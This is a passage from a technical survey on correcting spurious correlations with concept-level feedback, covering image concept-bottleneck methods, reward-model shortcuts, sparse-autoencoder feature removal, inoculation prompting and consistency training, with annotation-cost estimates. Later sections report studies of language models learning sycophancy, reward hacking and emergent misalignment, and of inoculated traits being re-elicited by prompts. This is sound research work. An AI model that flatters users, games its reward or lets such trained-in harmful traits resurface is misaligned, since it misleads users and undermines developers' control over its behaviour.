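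The original kind of bottleneck model needs concept labels on the training pictures. For Waterbirds, 112 yes-or-no labels on each of 4,795 pictures make 537,040 labels, over a hundred times as many as Group DRO needs. (The original bird collection already included them.) Newer versions avoid this work by taking the scores from CLIP. The *post-hoc* concept bottleneck model compares CLIP's vector for the picture, h(x), with its vector for the name of each concept, Cᵢ:

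cᵢ = (h(x) · Cᵢ) / ‖Cᵢ‖².

*Prototype networks* learn their concepts from parts of the training pictures, such as a patch with a wing or a patch with bamboo. The concepts have no names, but a user can look at the ten patches that activate each one most. In 2023, Bontempelli and colleagues introduced ProtoPDebug, a method for correcting these networks. The user marks misleading patches, the program collects them in a "forget set", and further training penalises the network for responding to them.

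### Turning marked concepts into weights

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, let the user make one decision per concept, to keep it or remove it. Their method, CBDebug, then works as follows:

1. Delete the marked concepts from the model.
2. Score every training picture on the marked concepts, using the model's own concept scores from before the deletion.
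3. Give each picture a weight, so that the scores no longer predict the label.
4. Mix images of marked concepts into the pictures with low weights, without changing the labels.
5. Retrain the model on the result.

Step 2 turns a few decisions about concepts into a label for every picture, as Clarify does with CLIP. These labels are continuous scores on several concepts at once, so they don't divide the data neatly into groups. Step 3 therefore uses *permutation weighting*. The program makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels at random, which breaks any connection between labels and concept scores. It then trains a second classifier, η, to tell whether a given combination of label yᵢ and scores vᵢ comes from the shuffled copy or the original. The weight is

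uᵢ = η(yᵢ, vᵢ) / (1 − η(yᵢ, vᵢ)),

where η is the estimated probability that the combination comes from the shuffled copy. If η is accurate, this ratio equals P(y)P(v)/P(y, v), which is how many times more common the combination would be if the label and the concepts were independent.

If a single concept identifies land perfectly, the exact weights for the Waterbirds dataset follow from its group sizes. Of the 4,795 pictures, 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have a land background. If bird type and background were independent, there would be 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 ≈ 825 waterbirds on land. There are only 56, so each gets a weight of 14.7. The last column shows the average weights that CBDebug produced from one user's feedback.

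| Group | Pictures | Number if independent | Exact weight | Weight in CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

The exact weights would put 74% of each class on land. CBDebug's weights put about 88% of landbirds and 39% of waterbirds on land, compared with 95% and 5% in the original data. The reweighting therefore removes only about half of the correlation, presumably because the concept scores and η are both imperfect.

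Step 4 is meant to reduce the remaining correlation. The lower a picture's weight, the more likely the program is to alter it. If every picture had its group's average weight from the last column, the program would alter all the waterbirds on water, 85% of the landbirds on land, 42% of the landbirds on water and none of the waterbirds on land. For a model with text concepts, the program blends three parts of the original picture with one part of a generated image of a marked concept. It picks that concept at random, so a waterbird on water may get some bamboo, which helps reduce the correlation, or more water, which doesn't. For a prototype network, the program pastes in patches instead.

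### Results with six users

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug with six computer science graduate students. Each student marked concepts in two kinds of model, a post-hoc model with text concepts and a prototype network called PIP-Net, on both Waterbirds and MetaShift. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the six sessions, or over three training runs for the original models.

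| Method | Text concepts, Waterbirds | Text concepts, MetaShift | Prototypes, Waterbirds | Prototypes, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Removal alone | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Removal, plain retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| ProtoPDebug | not applicable | not applicable | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 |
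| Reweighting, no mixing | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
| Mixing, no reweighting | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

The largest gain is for text concepts on Waterbirds, from 25.8% to 51.9%, but this figure is also the least certain. The standard deviation of 16.2 points over six sessions implies a standard error of about 6.6 points, and the true uncertainty may be larger because the sessions share three starting models. The advantage over plain retraining is probably real. The benefit of mixing in concept images is less clear, because reweighting alone did slightly better than the full method with text concepts, although mixing them in did seem to help the prototype network on Waterbirds.

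Even after correction, the text model is right about half the time in its worst group, no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues reached 79.5% with standard training on a larger version of CLIP, without a bottleneck or any feedback. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the bottleneck may have reduced accuracy by more than CBDebug recovered.

The prototype network started with a better score and gained 7.5 points on Waterbirds. Learning from failure (LfF), which uses no feedback about concepts, gained 3.5 points on the same network. On MetaShift the two methods scored almost the same, at 57.3% and 56.0%. ProtoPDebug brought no improvement on either dataset, though this is a single comparison by the developers of a rival method.

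The students had little trouble with image patches. Pairs of students who judged the same prototype network agreed on 97.9% of the concepts for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift. For text concepts, agreement was only 51.4% and 44.8%, which may help explain the large spread in the results. The text experiment was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers had put background concepts such as "harbor" and "bamboo" in the bank and told the students that some concepts might be spurious.

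### A language model as the judge

In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 replaced the students for the text concepts. Its prompt defined a spurious concept as one that isn't a physical part or property of the object and may correlate with the label because of bias in the dataset. The model classified each concept by its name. This is close to giving one instruction for the whole task, "use only the object itself", and having a program apply it.

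On Waterbirds, CBDebug with these judgements reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.3% ± 6.0, at least as high as with the students. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. CBDebug therefore outperformed the original model on CelebA only in the worst group, although Enouen and Galhotra write that it does so consistently.

Plain retraining on CelebA raised worst-group accuracy to 22.2% and average accuracy to 79.9%. A developer who values average accuracy might therefore prefer it to CBDebug.

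### Why deleting a concept is not enough

Deleting the marked concepts made the text models worse in most of these tests. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 25.8% to 2.5%. A made-up bottleneck model shows how this can happen. Let each concept be 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the model answer "waterbird" whenever

2 × water + 0.5 × hooked beak − 1 > 0.

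Suppose that all waterbirds have hooked beaks and no landbirds do. The model is right about waterbirds on water (score 1.5) and landbirds on land (score −1), and wrong about the other two groups. Deleting "water" leaves 0.5 × hooked beak − 1, which is never above zero, so the model now calls every bird a landbird. It had learned the right concept, hooked beak, but gave it too little weight to decide the answer alone. Also changing the constant from −1 to −0.25 would make the model right every time.

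The CelebA results look like a similar failure. After removal alone, average accuracy was 19.9%, about what the model would score if it labelled nearly everyone blond. PIP-Net did slightly better after removal, perhaps because it has 100 to 200 concepts, compared with 10 to 30 in the text model, so a larger number of useful ones remained.

Retraining can adjust the weights, but if the data haven't changed, the model can also start using new concepts that describe the same background. In one example, the original text model used "beach", "harbor" and "lake" to recognise waterbirds. After removal and plain retraining, it used "sea" and "water". For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". Students judged only the concepts the model was using, so they probably had no chance to mark the replacements. After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each class all described birds.

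DISC showed the same kind of substitution. When Wu and colleagues removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the concept bank, it identified "canopy", "ground" and "plant" as the spurious concepts for landbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The bank therefore doesn't need to contain a spurious feature's exact name for DISC to find it, but the feature is hard to delete because related concepts carry the same information.

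If the network never learned the core feature, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' test with digits and vehicles, deleting a concept may leave nothing useful. The earlier layers then have to learn new features.

### Concept leakage

A model can use the background even when none of its concepts describes one. *Concept leakage* means that a concept score carries information other than the concept in its name. Suppose that c is 1 for a hooked beak and −1 otherwise, and b is 1 for water and −1 for land. Two concepts that should both depend only on the beak have the scores

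s₁ = c + 0.1b and s₂ = c.

Each score looks like a good beak detector, but a linear classifier can combine them to recover the background b exactly, because 10 × (s₁ − s₂) = b. If the model rounds both scores to "yes" or "no", they become identical and the classifier can no longer recover the background.

Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, measured leakage on Waterbirds with 112 concepts that all describe a bird's appearance. A classifier could predict whether the background was land or water from the concept scores of a CLIP-based bottleneck model with 72.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the scores came from a bottleneck model trained on human yes-or-no annotations, the accuracy was 53.0%.

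The same two models reached 31.6% and 85.0% accuracy in the worst group. An ordinary network without a bottleneck reached 72.6%, so a model restricted to concepts about birds can rely on the background even more than an unrestricted one. The CLIP-based model had no background concept for a user to remove.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the leakage comes from CLIP's biases and how much from continuous scores, because the two models differ in both respects. To get yes-or-no annotations more cheaply, the researchers also asked LLaVA, a model that takes pictures and text, whether each bird had each attribute. On average, only 21% of its "yes" answers for an attribute were correct. Yet a bottleneck model trained on its answers reached 80.8% accuracy in the worst group, almost as high as with human annotations. Evidently, concept scores can be useful for classifying birds even when they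 don't match the concepts they are named after very well.

Some of LLaVA's errors came directly from the background. In pictures of can openers and letter openers, it often called the tool wooden when the table under it was wooden. When Kim, Wang and Qiu removed the background, the share of can openers it called wooden fell from 21% to 3%.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists several remedies for leakage. Some add unnamed concepts to the bottleneck, or a second path from the picture to the label, so that the named concepts don't have to carry the extra information. This may make the named concepts more accurate, but it is a doubtful remedy for spurious correlations, because information about the background could pass through the unnamed concepts or the second path, where a user can't recognise it and mark it for removal.

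### When concepts occur together

Concept detectors also learn from data, so they can pick up misleading correlations just like the classifier they are supposed to correct. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher edited the bill out of a bird photograph. Their model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It still predicted two of the three when they removed the whole head, so it must have inferred these attributes from the rest of the picture.

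They also tested this on generated pictures of simple shapes, controlling how often two shapes occurred together. When a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together in training, the model recognised the torus in 99.5% of new pictures without that correlation, but was right about the icosphere in only 43.1%. It had learned to recognise the torus and used it as a proxy for the icosphere. With all the training data, accuracy on the icosphere dropped only when the correlation was about 0.9 or higher, but with less data, weaker correlations also reduced it. Training a separate model for each concept, and giving more weight to pictures that show only one of the two, gave promising first results.

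Real concepts are often highly correlated. In the bird collection, a blue forehead usually comes with a blue crown, and among German traffic signs, only the stop sign is octagonal and only it has the word "stop" on it. Heidemann and colleagues point out that ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model has confused two such concepts, because the test pictures contain the same correlations. They instead measure accuracy separately on pictures that show only one of the two concepts, which is worst-group accuracy applied to concepts instead of classes. This requires such pictures, and the traffic-sign data had none for many pairs of concepts.

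When concepts are correlated, feedback about one can also affect another. Most Waterbirds training pictures with a water background show waterbirds, so a "beach" detector trained on them may partly respond to gulls. If a user then marks "beach" as misleading, CBDebug sets weights that make the detector's score independent of the label. This would also remove the connection between gulls and the label "waterbird", which the model should keep.

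## Misleading correlations in language models

An image classifier that relies on the background misclassifies some birds. A language model writes its own output, so it can also learn to produce the misleading feature. For example, it will flatter if its training examples reward flattery.

A chat model can learn from misleading correlations when developers train it on human preferences. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns from many such choices to score answers, and the developers train the chat model, called the *policy*, to write answers that score highly.

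### What a comparison leaves open

The preferred answer may be more accurate than the other one, but also longer, more flattering or more neatly formatted. The data record which answer people chose, not why. Reward models usually assume that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r is the score. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

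Suppose the score is w_a × accuracy + w_l × length, with length in hundreds of words, and the chosen answer in every pair is one point more accurate and 100 words longer. The probability of each choice is then σ(w_a + w_l). The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give 88%, so a reward for accuracy and a reward for length fit the comparisons equally well. Pairs in which both answers are the same length would help, just as waterbirds on land do.

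The policy's training makes the problem worse. It maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref the model before this training, and KL a measure of how far apart they are. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer y by a factor proportional to e^(r(y)/β). With weights of (1, 1) and β = 0.5, 200 words of padding add 2 to the score and make an answer e⁴ ≈ 55 times more likely relative to an equally accurate one without padding. If 1 in 100 answers had this padding before training, about 36 in 100 will have it afterwards. A bird classifier meets misleading pictures only as often as they turn up, whereas a policy learns to produce misleading answers because they score well.

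### Penalising known shortcuts in a reward model

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat length, tone and *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering the user) as shortcuts of the same kind as image backgrounds. Their method, PRISM, is unrelated to the image method of that name. It computes several features Φ_j of each answer. A program counts characters and measures the variety of the vocabulary, while GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. For a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B, the training loss is

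−log σ(r(A) − r(B) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ corr(r, Φ_j)².

K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting it gives more weight to pairs that can't be ranked using the shortcuts. But λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, so this raises a pair's influence on training by at most 11%. The second term, which penalises any correlation between scores and features, probably matters more.

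That penalty applies to legitimate correlations as well as misleading ones. Suppose that quality q and length l both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, because good answers often need more room. A reward model that measures quality perfectly would then incur the penalty. It could avoid the penalty by scoring q − 0.3l instead, but it would then mark answers down for being long. Including helpfulness is even stranger because, taken literally, it discourages the reward model from preferring helpful answers.

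On RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons, PRISM averaged 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the best rival. Ye and colleagues report an average of 83.6% for ordinary training on the same base model, but the four category scores they list for it average 84.7%, so PRISM's gain is about 3 points instead of 4. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers to expose shortcuts, PRISM averaged 71.0% and the best rival 70.1%. PRISM was right on 90.6% of the easy pairs but only 46.9% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Five of the twelve other models did better on the hard pairs.

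The PRISM model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. This confirms that the penalty worked on shortcuts the researchers had thought of. Comparisons against GPT-4 are better evidence because they test the trained policies' answers. Policies trained with PRISM won more of these comparisons than policies trained with three other reward models, and their answers stayed moderate in length.

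People supplied the concepts here by listing the suspected shortcuts, and programs scored every answer for those shortcuts. Ye and colleagues say the method needs no extra annotation of attributes, but GPT-4o annotates them, much as CLIP does in Clarify.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

A person can also look for the misleading concept inside the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits* on a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so no reweighting of the examples could have separated gender from profession.

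Their method, SHIFT, uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part left unexplained. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero for any given text, which tends to give each direction a meaning people can recognise. Unlike a concept activation vector, these directions don't require examples of a concept chosen in advance.

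SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training data would change if each feature were set to zero. To a first approximation, the change is −fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ, where m is the performance measure.
2. Have a person read texts in which each influential feature is active and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data.

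Marks and colleagues inspected 67 features and removed 55, including some that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers would be correct if they were read as guesses of gender, so 50% means the answers are unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
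|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT performed almost as well as training on balanced data, without using any balanced data. Human judgement also worked better than gender labels for choosing which features to remove. When Marks and colleagues used gender labels to find and remove the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender, worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%.

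Retraining helped even though gender still predicted every label. In the experiments with concept bottleneck models, by contrast, retraining on unchanged data had let the model replace "beach" with "sea". Here, removing the features may have left the model few other traces of gender to use.

Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT works even when nobody knows the unintended signal in advance. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the people judging the features had built the dataset and knew that the signal was gender. A test would be more convincing if the judges knew only that the task was to recognise professions. The model also had only 70 million parameters, and the autoencoders left 1–15% of the variation in its activations unexplained. The judges would not see a misleading feature in that remainder.

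In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), researchers blocked autoencoder features while fine-tuning the language model ClinicalBERT on hospital text. Blocking features related to artefacts of the records improved the model's predictions. As a control, they blocked the same number of features related to mortality, which made the predictions worse. The improvement therefore depended on which concepts were blocked.

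### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also removes concepts during training. Suppose that the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the unwanted concept. CAFT replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − VVᵀh,

which deletes everything along those directions. The gradient passes through the same projection, so training receives no signal to move these activations along V. P-ClArC, by contrast, deletes a direction only after training.

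*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with other methods in nine experiments where each training set taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the examples were French answers recommending extreme sports, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly harmful. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow training leads to such a spread of bad behaviour. The main measure was how strongly the trained model showed each trait on new prompts, usually scored by another language model.

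Averaged over the nine experiments, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best alternatives. The uncertainty is large, and Riché and colleagues were testing CAFT as a rival to their own method. Still, the result gives no reason to expect deleting a concept to be generally the best way to keep a model from learning it. CAFT also requires someone to find the directions in V first, and it deletes only the part of the concept that those directions capture.

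### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the request when the model is in use. This method needs no access to the model's activations.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on restaurant reviews that a language model had to score from 0 to 4. They selected the training data so that every review mentioning the restaurant's ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. They reversed the correlation in the test data, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

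One training instruction was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." Averaged over at least ten runs, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading correlation. Instructions that made the same claim about food or shoe size did much worse, so the gain came from naming the right concept, not from adding a sentence to the prompt.

The method seems paradoxical, but there is a simple explanation. If the instruction already makes the model give high scores to reviews that mention ambiance, the training examples have less left to teach it about ambiance. Wichers and colleagues sketch this as an equation. Let T be the strength of the unwanted trait and T* its strength in the training data. Then

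T(after, no prompt) − T(before, no prompt) = k × (T* − T(before, with prompt)),

where k is the share of the learning that carries over when the prompt is gone. Suppose that T* is 100 and that the untrained model shows the trait at a level of 10 without the instruction and 80 with it. If k is 0.9, inoculated training raises the level without the instruction by 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, to 28. Ordinary training would raise it to 100.

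According to this equation, instructions that bring out the trait more strongly beforehand should protect better. The correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how well it protected was 0.90 in the restaurant task and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tasks.

The equation also explains a failure in which asking for playfulness kept the model from learning empathy as well as playfulness. The training answers showed both traits, and because playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway, the instruction brought out both. A single phrase can therefore remove a core feature along with the spurious one, as with the "beach" detector that responds to gulls.

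In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals, though it learned the capitals less well than without the instruction. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three datasets.

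They also tested whether the model has to understand the instruction. They taught a smaller model that a persona called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked only after this training.

In inoculation prompting, as in Clarify, a person describes the concept in one sentence. But the model being trained, rather than CLIP, has to recognise the concept in each example and adjust its answers accordingly, so the method only works on behaviour that a prompt can bring out. Riché and colleagues trained a model to answer in French written in a cipher, and wanted it to learn the French but not the cipher. The model couldn't write the cipher on request, so the method didn't stop it from learning the cipher. The method also failed to suppress hate speech in a model that refused to produce any when asked.

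Their alternative, the *inoculation adapter*, replaces the sentence with examples. They train a small set of extra weights on examples that show only the unwanted trait, freeze these weights, attach them during the main training and then discard them. The adapters worked in both of these cases, but somebody has to write or generate the examples.

### How the trait comes back

Inoculation makes the unwanted behaviour depend on the prompt instead of removing it. When Wichers and colleagues told their inoculated model to favour reviews that mention ambiance, it relied on ambiance more than a model trained without inoculation did. This may be harmless in a program that only scores reviews with one fixed prompt, but it matters more in a chat model, whose users can write any prompt.

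Riché and colleagues found that prompts with the same keywords or structure as the original instruction could bring the trait back, as could prompts that negated the instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured the effect in a model inoculated with an invented word for a quarantined setting. Misalignment was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, 0.51 with one that mentioned quarantine, and 0.43 with one that mentioned a simulation.

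Similarity of wording is an imperfect guide to which prompts are dangerous. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a better predictor was how closely the model's activations on a prompt resembled those during inoculated training. The evidence is only correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the inoculation prompt only to training examples that show the unwanted trait. The others get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negations of the instruction, so that the model can learn more precisely which prompt goes with the trait. This remedy brings back example-by-example supervision, because a person or program must first sort the examples. Such sorting wouldn't be possible in the restaurant data, where every review fits the misleading rule.

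### Training for consistency

*Consistency training* rewards a model when its outputs agree, for instance across repeated attempts at a question or different wordings of it. Most versions need no human labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether it removes unwanted behaviours, including reliance on ambiance in restaurant reviews.

The researchers first fine-tuned models on 2,019 reviews with the misleading correlation. The models then labelled other prompts using one of five procedures, such as choosing the most confident of three answers, and trained on those labels. To measure success, they counted how often a model still followed the ambiance rule on 4,279 reviews that broke the correlation.

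These five procedures had no systematic effect on the shortcut. Reliance on ambiance fell in 50% of 173 runs and rose or stayed the same in the rest. A likely reason is that a model that has learned the ambiance rule applies it on every attempt. Its answers then share a source of error, so their agreement is not evidence that they are correct, and choosing between them seldom changes the score.

Two further methods use pairs of prompts in which only one prompt contains a cue that triggers the bad behaviour, so the researchers supply the concept by choosing the cue. Training the model to give matching answers to both prompts lowered its reliance on ambiance by 13.2 points on average, while training it to have matching activations raised that reliance by 9.5 points. Neither result is significant. The first method reduced reliance on ambiance in 14 of 20 runs and the second in 6 of 20, and a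 split at least as uneven as either would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

Consistency training did change other habits. It generally reduced *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but increased sycophancy. Only 25% of 174 runs with the five labelling procedures made models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is stable because agreeing with the user follows a single pattern, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. This doesn't explain why reliance on ambiance, which also follows a single pattern, stayed the same. Sycophancy increased mainly in base models. For Llama 3.1, the increase averaged 19.8 points in the base versions and was close to zero in versions already trained to follow instructions.

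### Written principles as supervision

A developer can also describe good answers in writing and have a model apply the description. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and developers train on the results. A principle such as "do not flatter the user" is concept-level feedback, which the model turns into a corrected answer for each example.

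Two of the procedures that Africa and Mani tested resemble parts of this method. In *self-refinement*, the model reviews its draft and writes an improved version. In *self-rewarding*, it grades its answer from 0 to 5 against a written rubric for the task. Neither significantly affected the ambiance shortcut. Self-refinement increased sycophancy by an average of 7.8 points, and self-rewarding increased it by 6.0.

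This is weak evidence against written principles. The refinement prompt is a request for improvement that names no fault, so it is a general warning rather than feedback about a concept. Self-rewarding has a rubric, but it keeps every answer as training data and only adds the grade in front, so the model also trains on answers to which it gave low grades. In both cases, the judge is the model that has already learned the misleading correlation. A fairer test on the restaurant reviews would use a principle that names ambiance and a judge that was not trained on the biased data.

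An independent judge would not be enough to prevent sycophancy. When Africa and Mani had a separately trained reward model choose the answers, sycophancy still increased. They don't establish why, but this would happen if the reward model had learned from human preferences to favour agreement.

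## What concept-level feedback costs and where it fails

To correct a model with a phrase, someone has to find the spurious feature, describe it, have a program label the pictures using that description, and check the result. This mainly saves the work of labelling by hand. How much it saves depends on how many pictures there are and whether the program can recognise the concept.

### Minutes for a phrase, hours for labels

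Lee and colleagues compare their participants' average of 2.7 minutes with labelling times that Chang, Yang and Igarashi measured in 2022. Annotators in that study took 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits well and 10.2 minutes for 100 handwritten Japanese characters. The table applies both rates to group labels.

| Pictures to label | Number | At 4.4 minutes per 100 | At 10.2 minutes per 100 |
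|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, whole training set | 4,795 | 3.5 hours | 8.2 hours |
| Waterbirds, training pictures of waterbirds only | 1,113 | 49 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Waterbirds, validation set | about 1,200 | 53 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| ImageNet, 31 classes of about 1,300 | 40,300 | 30 hours | 69 hours |

At the faster rate, an annotator could label only 61 pictures in the 2.7 minutes it takes to write the phrase. Labelling the whole Waterbirds training set would take about 78 times as long as writing the phrase. But each participant described the errors in only one class, and Clarify splits only that class before retraining. Labelling that class by hand takes 49 minutes, which is 18 times as long as writing the phrase.

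Lee and colleagues don't report how long the 31 ImageNet phrases took. A realistic guess is 4.5 hours, at 2.7 minutes for each of the 100 classes they searched. Labelling the pictures in the 31 classes would require the same search, because annotators need to know which feature to label, and then another 30 hours. On a dataset of this size, writing phrases instead of labelling pictures saves most of the work even if these estimates are off by a factor of two or three.

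### What the comparison leaves out

The labelling times come from a different task, picking one of ten digits. Deciding whether a bird is on land or water is probably quicker, especially with a good interface. ImageNet's annotators saw many pictures at once and clicked on those that showed a given class. *Neglected Free Lunch* (Han, Choe and colleagues, 2023) repeated that procedure with 48 pictures per page. About 5% of the training pictures of waterbirds show them on land, so an annotator would click on only two or three per page.

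The 2.7-minute average also includes people whose phrases didn't help. The average gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.4 points, with a standard deviation of 9.0. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the participants did no better than standard training, even with the best of their phrases. Asking more people is a quick remedy. If five people work independently and each has an 18 in 25 chance of naming the background, as in the study, there is an 86% chance that at least three will name it, and the work takes 13.5 minutes in total.

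A developer can also spend the time labelling the validation set, which is all DFR needs. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, DFR scored nine points higher on the worst group than the average participant did. That gain seems worth the fifty extra minutes if someone has already identified the background as the problem.

Checking whether retraining fixed the model's errors also takes labels, because Clarify's error score describes only the old model. Measuring a group's accuracy to within a few points takes about 100 pictures from that group. In data as skewed as the Waterbirds training set, finding that many waterbirds on land means looking through about 2,000 waterbirds, which takes 88 minutes at the faster rate. With the search and this check included, correcting the model with a phrase takes about 1.5 hours, which is only about three times faster than the roughly 5 hours needed to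 label the whole training set.

These figures exclude the cost of building CLIP, the model that matches pictures to phrases. Leaving it out is fair as long as CLIP recognises the concept, because its developers have already paid that cost and thousands of people use the model.

### What labels and edits cost

Han and colleagues paid $24,000 for one annotation of each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training pictures, or 1.9 cents per picture. They estimate that the original procedure, which used ten annotators per picture, would have cost $240,000. At 1.9 cents per picture, group labels would cost about $90 for the Waterbirds training set and $755 for the 31 ImageNet classes. Labels that require more thought cost more. Han and colleagues paid $10,000, or 12 cents per picture, for 82,783 pictures from COCO, a collection of cluttered scenes in which annotators mark every kind of object they find.

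Lee and colleagues say instance-level supervision is too expensive when class labels have already used up most of the budget. That is plausible for a dataset like ImageNet, but almost any project could afford $90.

Some instance-level supervision is free, because an annotator who clicks on a picture to select it usually clicks on the object. Han and colleagues found that 82.9% of the clicks they checked on ImageNet fell inside the object's bounding box, and that 92.3% of the markers in COCO landed on the right object. They trained models to predict these positions along with the labels, and report that this reduced reliance on the background. But a developer has to record the clicks during the original labelling. ImageNet's makers hadn't, so Han and colleagues had to pay for the labelling again. Clicks also can't correct a model's reliance on a spurious feature that lies on the object itself,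 such as a colour cast.

Rewriting examples by hand takes far longer than labelling them. *BC Protocol* (2026) cites reports of 4 to 5 minutes per rewritten example, about as long as 100 simple labels take. The figure is second-hand and comes from a paper promoting an alternative, but it agrees with the several minutes per film review that Kaushik and colleagues reported. At this rate, their 1,707 rewritten reviews would take 114 to 142 hours, and their 6,664 edited sentence pairs 444 to 555 hours. The edits also leave traces that allowed a BERT model to tell original reviews from rewritten ones with 77.3% accuracy.

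### When labels are the better choice

Labels and phrases both require someone to find the spurious feature first, so the search doesn't affect which is cheaper. Let c be the time to label one picture, N the number of pictures that need labels, and V the time it takes to get a program that recognises the concept and to confirm that it works. The phrase is cheaper when

V < c × N.

For a common concept such as "forest", V may be a few minutes with CLIP. The phrase then saves a lot of time on 40,300 pictures, but at most 4.4 minutes on 100. Methods that need few labels, such as DFR, also reduce the phrase's advantage by making N smaller.

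If no available model recognises the concept, somebody has to train one, which usually takes labelled examples. If a detector needs 500 of them, a developer with 500 pictures or fewer might as well label them all and skip the detector. Bender and colleagues' follicle dataset has 1,507 microscope images. Labelling each follicle as large or small would take a little over an hour at the faster rate, probably less time than finding and testing a model that can judge the size of a rat follicle.

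Concept-level feedback would be most valuable in some of the specialist fields where it is least likely to work without a specially trained model. If a radiologist needs one minute per image, labelling 1,200 images takes 20 hours, so using a phrase instead would save a lot of expensive time, but CLIP covers such images poorly.

### Features that people cannot name

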